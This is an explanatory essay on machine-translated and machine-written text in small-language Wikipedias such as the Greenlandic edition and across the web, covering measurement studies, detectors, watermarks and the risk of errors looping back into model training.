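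## Machine-written text in small-language Wikipedias and on the wider web

OpenAI could search its own fine-tuning data for goblins, but developers who collect text from the web have much less control over its contents and usually cannot tell which pages a model wrote. In a language with few writers, a few people with a translation program can produce a large part of the online text in that language.

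### The Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic, which about 60,000 people speak, had its own Wikipedia edition for some two decades. Jacob Judah described the edition's decline for MIT Technology Review in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (25 September 2025). Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic in Copenhagen, took over as administrator about four years earlier. He found some 1,500 articles, nearly all written by people who did not speak the language, and deleted almost all of them. A growing number seemed to have been pasted from machine translators. They contained grammatical errors and meaningless words, and one gave Canada's population as 41.

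Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which retells the case, adds that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to outsiders. The contributors could not read what they had posted, so they could not tell that it was wrong.

On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces one committee member's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-written text, which came first from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator had to find and delete it, with no community to share the work. The remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

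Google Translate added Greenlandic only in June 2024, so it cannot have produced the articles that Wehr deleted when he took over. Deleting an article also does not remove it from datasets that developers have already copied.

### How common the problem is

Volunteers who work on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40 and 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are the volunteers' estimates, not counts from a random sample. MIT Technology Review audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. The Inuktitut estimate is hard to compare with the volunteers' figures because it leaves out very short pages and includes any page with a machine-translated passage.

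*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) used Wikipedia's own records to flag articles, on a fixed set of topics, that were created with Wikipedia's translation tool or showed signs of a bot (a program that edits automatically). It flagged 44 of 106 articles in Swahili, or 41.5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in Hindi and 7 per cent or less in most European editions. Editors may have corrected flagged translations before publishing them, so these figures are not error rates. The count misses text translated elsewhere and pasted in, and it identifies bots by usernames ending in "bot".

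Automatically written articles also predate today's language models. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, cite an estimate that bots wrote 99 per cent of the 6.1 million articles in the edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language. They applied filters normally used on raw web pages to every edition except English. One filter removed characters from the wrong script, and the others removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Together the filters discarded about 29 per cent of all articles but only 12 per cent of the characters, because many of the discarded articles were very short. In the Yoruba edition, the filter for exact duplicates alone removed almost 60 per cent of the articles, and many of those consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

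Size alone did not determine quality. Of the languages with the least data, 113 had editions in the best of four quality groups. Tatariya and colleagues take this as a sign that those editions have dedicated moderators.

### From one translator to the next

The feared loop begins when a machine translator produces faulty text and a contributor posts it as an article. A crawler then copies the article into a dataset, and a developer trains the next translator on that dataset. If the new translator repeats the error, contributors can use it to produce more articles that contain it.

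Small languages are vulnerable to faulty translations on Wikipedia partly because the site may supply a large share of their text. In a hypothetical example, developers find one million words of reliable text in a language, and its Wikipedia adds another million, half of them in faulty translations. A quarter of the training text is then faulty. The same half-million words would make up about one part in 20 million of FineWeb.

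Small editions also have fewer readers who can correct mistakes. If contributors add $b$ faulty sentences a month and readers correct a share $c$ of those present, the number of faulty sentences follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + b,$$

which settles at $b/c$. This is the equation for loop gain with $g = 1-c$. At 100 new faulty sentences a month, an edition whose readers correct half of them each month settles at 200. If they correct only 1 per cent, the number rises towards 10,000, though it takes almost six years to get halfway there.

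Wikipedia also influences which other web pages enter the training data. Tatariya and colleagues note that a widely used program for sorting Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia. If the Greenlandic articles in such a program's training data are nonsense, it may accept similar nonsense from other sites as Greenlandic and reject some real Greenlandic. Researchers have also built many multilingual tests from Wikipedia, so a model that has learned an edition's errors could score well on a test made from the same articles.

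### Did later models become worse?

Good evidence supports the first part of the loop. Judah's reporting and the committee's decision both describe machine translations in articles, and developers have long trained models on Wikipedia. Google trained Multilingual BERT, an influential early language model, on Wikipedia editions in about a hundred languages. But companies rarely publish all their training data, so outsiders usually cannot trace a translation system's error to a particular article.

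Showing that machine-translated articles made later translators worse would require a further comparison. Researchers could train two translators that differ only in whether their data include these articles, then test both on sentences translated by fluent speakers. Neither the Greenlandic case nor the estimates for other editions include such a test. Poor Greenlandic translations might result from polluted data or from having very little data of any kind. Vanmassenhove (2026) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that retraining on translated text could erase rare grammatical forms, but this is a position paper and does not measure any such loss.

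Tatariya and colleagues come closest to a test, because they trained models on both the raw and the filtered editions. Their first experiment trained a small model from scratch for each of 50 languages and tested how well it recognised the topic of a text. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from zero to one, even though the filtered data were smaller. When they instead discarded the same number of articles at random, scores were lower on average, so the text the filters removed was less useful than ordinary articles. The Cebuano model improved by 12 per cent with filtering.

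For Acehnese, an Indonesian language, filtering instead lowered the model's score by 0.12. The Acehnese edition had only 13,000 articles, and the filters removed more than half of them. When very little text is available, even repetitive articles can therefore be worth keeping. In a second experiment, the researchers gave further training to XLM-R, a larger model already trained on many languages, and the Acehnese score rose by 0.08 with filtered text. All but one of the adapted models did better on a reading comprehension test with the filtered text. A third experiment, with a single model for 100 languages, found only small differences, and filtering slightly lowered most scores on a logical inference test.

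These results support the view that poor articles can harm a model, particularly in the worst editions. They do not isolate the effect of machine translation, because the filters mostly remove copies and foreign characters and would miss a faulty translation in the right script. The experiments also compare two versions of the data at one time, so they do not show what happens when successive translators learn from one another.

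### How much of the web is machine-written?

For widely used languages, researchers can measure the spread of machine-written text with detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a passage. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study published on 20 August, sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers scored the pages with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). In July 2026, 10 per cent of pages scored at least 0.2. With 10,000 pages, random sampling adds an uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points either way.

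The detector's errors matter more. Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96 per cent. Most pages are easy cases that both detectors classify as human-written, which raises the agreement rate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5.4 per cent, and that both flagged slightly less than half of the pages that either one flagged. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the classification of any single page.

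Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a preprint, arrive at a much higher figure. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimate that 24 per cent contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. They also used Open Pangram, along with a second detector for English pages, but corrected for the detectors' errors. In its simplest form, such a correction starts from

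$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p),$$

where $f$ is the share of pages flagged, $p$ is the true share, $s$ is the chance of flagging a machine-written page and $a$ is the chance of wrongly flagging a human one. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

With Pew's $f = 10$ per cent and $a = 1$ per cent, the true share is about 10 per cent if the detector catches 90 per cent of machine-written pages. The true share would be 24 per cent only if the detector missed more than 60 per cent of them.

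Language does not explain the gap either. Visokay and colleagues find machine-written text more often in English, so Pew's restriction to English pages should have raised its figure. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew's text files can include menus, which may hide signs of machine writing in the article. These choices may account for part of the difference. The correction is also imperfect, since it still gives between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent for 2019, depending on how well connected a site is, although language models wrote hardly any web text that year.

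| Study | What it measured | Share written or edited by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, as cited by Pew Research Center | Newly published websites in the Internet Archive | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026, corrected | 24% |

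The agreement at 35 per cent is encouraging, but only 10 to 15 per cent of Pew's pages carried a publication date, and those may be unusual. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Graphite, which found that the share of machine-written text among new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Their own estimate for the whole web rose by 8.1 percentage points a year over a similar period. Both findings can be true because new pages gradually replace old ones. If 35 per cent of new pages and 10 per cent of all pages are machine-written, and a quarter of the web is replaced every year, the overall share rises by about six points in the next year even if the share among new pages stays the same.

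Machine-written text is also unevenly spread. In Pew's samples from 2026, detectors flagged 9.4 per cent of .com pages but only about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by the links they receive from other well-linked sites. They put the machine-written share at 27.5 per cent for the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6 per cent for the most connected. Each page takes the rank of its site, so an article in a tiny Wikipedia edition would presumably have counted in the most connected group.

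### Why a share of pages is not a share of training text

Models are trained on tokens, and pages differ in length, so the machine-written share of pages can differ from the machine-written share of training text. If machine-written pages average 300 words and others average 900, then 24 per cent of pages supply only about 10 per cent of the words. If the averages are swapped, the same pages supply 49 per cent. Both studies also count pages that a person wrote and a model edited, which may contain mostly human-written sentences.

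Filtering changes the share of machine-written pages again. If a filter accepts 8 per cent of human-written pages but 12 per cent of machine-written ones, a share of 24 per cent becomes 32 per cent. This could happen if the filter gives higher scores to a tidy style, as the FineWeb-Edu classifier seemed to. Removing near-duplicates might lower the share, since sites that produce pages in bulk often repeat themselves.

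Developers also combine snapshots from many years, add books and code, and sometimes repeat sources they trust. Most of the snapshots in FineWeb date from before ChatGPT. Some developers then deliberately add large amounts of synthetic text, none of which appears in a survey of the web. The 35 per cent found among recent pages is probably a better starting point than the share of all pages for the calculations of how much new real data a model needs, but only if the developer does not filter the pages it collects.

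### Four ways to tell sources apart

Detectors of machine-written text work in two main ways. Open Pangram is a language model fine-tuned on examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars needs no such examples and compares how predictable a passage is to two closely related language models. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram wrongly flagged human writing as machine-written less often than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages, but more often on .com pages.

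Detectors of machine-written text perform worst where small languages most need them. In a multilingual test, the detector Binoculars caught only 15 per cent of machine-written texts outside English. Suppose 10 per cent of a dataset is machine-written and a developer deletes every flagged page. A detector that catches 90 per cent of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones reduces the machine-written share to about 1 per cent. One that catches only 15 per cent leaves it at almost 9 per cent. *WETBench* (2025), a test built from Wikipedia text, found that every family of detector also performed poorly on that text.

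Detectors also have to keep up with changes in how models write. Pew counted words that models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry". In pages published since ChatGPT's release, these words rose from 12 per 10,000 in early 2023 to 28 in late 2025, then fell slightly to 26 in early 2026, although the share of flagged pages kept rising. A list of such words would soon go out of date. Using two detectors from the same company does not provide an independent check. Visokay and colleagues left the commercial version of Pangram out of their main estimate because its errors were too similar to those of the open version.

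A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's operator adds as the text is generated. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which *SynthSentry* cites, describes a scheme in which a secret rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and the program slightly favours green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a human text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of seven. A watermarked text with 150 green tokens would be seven standard deviations above that average. A 20-token text with 15 green ones would be only about two above its average, so short passages are hard to classify. Rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and translating it replaces the tokens. The method also depends on operators choosing to use it, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out.

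Provenance records can identify machine-written text without guessing from style. For example, Wikipedia's tag for its translation tool made the Swahili count possible. But only some tools create these records, and the records are usually lost when text is copied to another site. They also don't show whether text is accurate. A fluent speaker may have carefully corrected a tagged translation, and an untagged page may be nonsense that someone pasted in.

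For small languages, it may be better to collect text whose origin is known from the start. Microsoft reports that it worked with the government of Nunavut, a Canadian territory where many people speak Inuktitut, to build a community-owned translation memory, a store of sentences matched with their translations. The company's account does not show how the resulting translator compares with one trained on Wikipedia.

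For English, the simplest protection against machine-written text is an archive from before 2022, since it predates ChatGPT. Such an archive is out of date, and it is less reliable for small languages. Bots had already filled the Cebuano Wikipedia by then, and machine translations had reached the Greenlandic one, so a developer who used a 2020 copy of either as a sample of human writing would include machine-written text.

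### Testing a whole dataset

A developer may not need to know who wrote each page, only whether a collection as a whole looks unusual. *SynthSentry*, released in September 2026, tests for this with three measurements: the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. Machine-written text should have less of all three. The program compares the results with a reference sample of older human text, using the Mahalanobis distance

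$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

$f$ holds the three measurements, $\mu$ holds their averages in the reference sample, and $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary together. If the measurements varied independently and a dataset differed from the averages by two, one and two standard deviations, its distance would be $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$. When two measurements usually move together, the formula avoids counting the same difference twice.

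The method shows some promise, but the tests were tiny. In one, the researchers mixed a few human sentences with repetitive templates in different proportions. The rank correlation between the score and the true proportion was 0.93, but word variety alone reached 0.97, and the crude templates made the mixtures unusually easy to assess by word variety. In another test, with text from a small instruction-tuned model, a randomly chosen machine-written document scored as more suspicious than a human one about 93 per cent of the time, but the test used only 12 documents of each kind.

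When the researchers set the threshold using the same 15 documents they had used to fit the reference, they wrongly flagged 21 per cent of legal, clinical and encyclopaedic texts, against a target of 5 per cent. When they set it using a separate set of 100 documents, the rate fell to about 4 per cent. The researchers did not test writing by non-native speakers, whose simpler vocabulary might look machine-made.

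They also tried removing the most suspicious parts of a dataset before training a model on eight invented facts. Without any removal, the model learned nearly all of the facts despite the synthetic text, so there was no damage to repair. When they removed three-quarters of the dataset, they also removed some of the facts, and the model recalled fewer. They did not test text from several generations of retraining.

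Computing time is another obstacle. On one processor core, without the usual optimizations, the full test took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens. At that rate, testing all of FineWeb would take 55 to 106 million core-hours. A random sample would be enough to estimate the score of the whole collection, but removing the bad parts requires scoring all of it. The test also needs a clean reference sample in the right language, which may not exist for Greenlandic.

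### Errors that return without retraining

Answer engines such as Perplexity search the web and place the pages they find in a language model's input, so a false claim can reach a reader as soon as a search retrieves it. The reader may then repeat it on another page, which the engine can later retrieve as a second source. Wikipedia had a version of this loop long before language models. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites cases, documented by 2009, in which newspapers repeated invented claims from Wikipedia, which then cited the newspapers as verification. Exposure differs between engines because ChatGPT relies more on Wikipedia, while Perplexity draws heavily on Reddit. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found that some machine-written sites seem to exist to earn money from advertisements, but left their effect on search results to future work. Corrections can also reach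 readers faster through search than through training. Once an editor fixes an article, the next search may retrieve the new version, though any copies on other sites will still contain the error.
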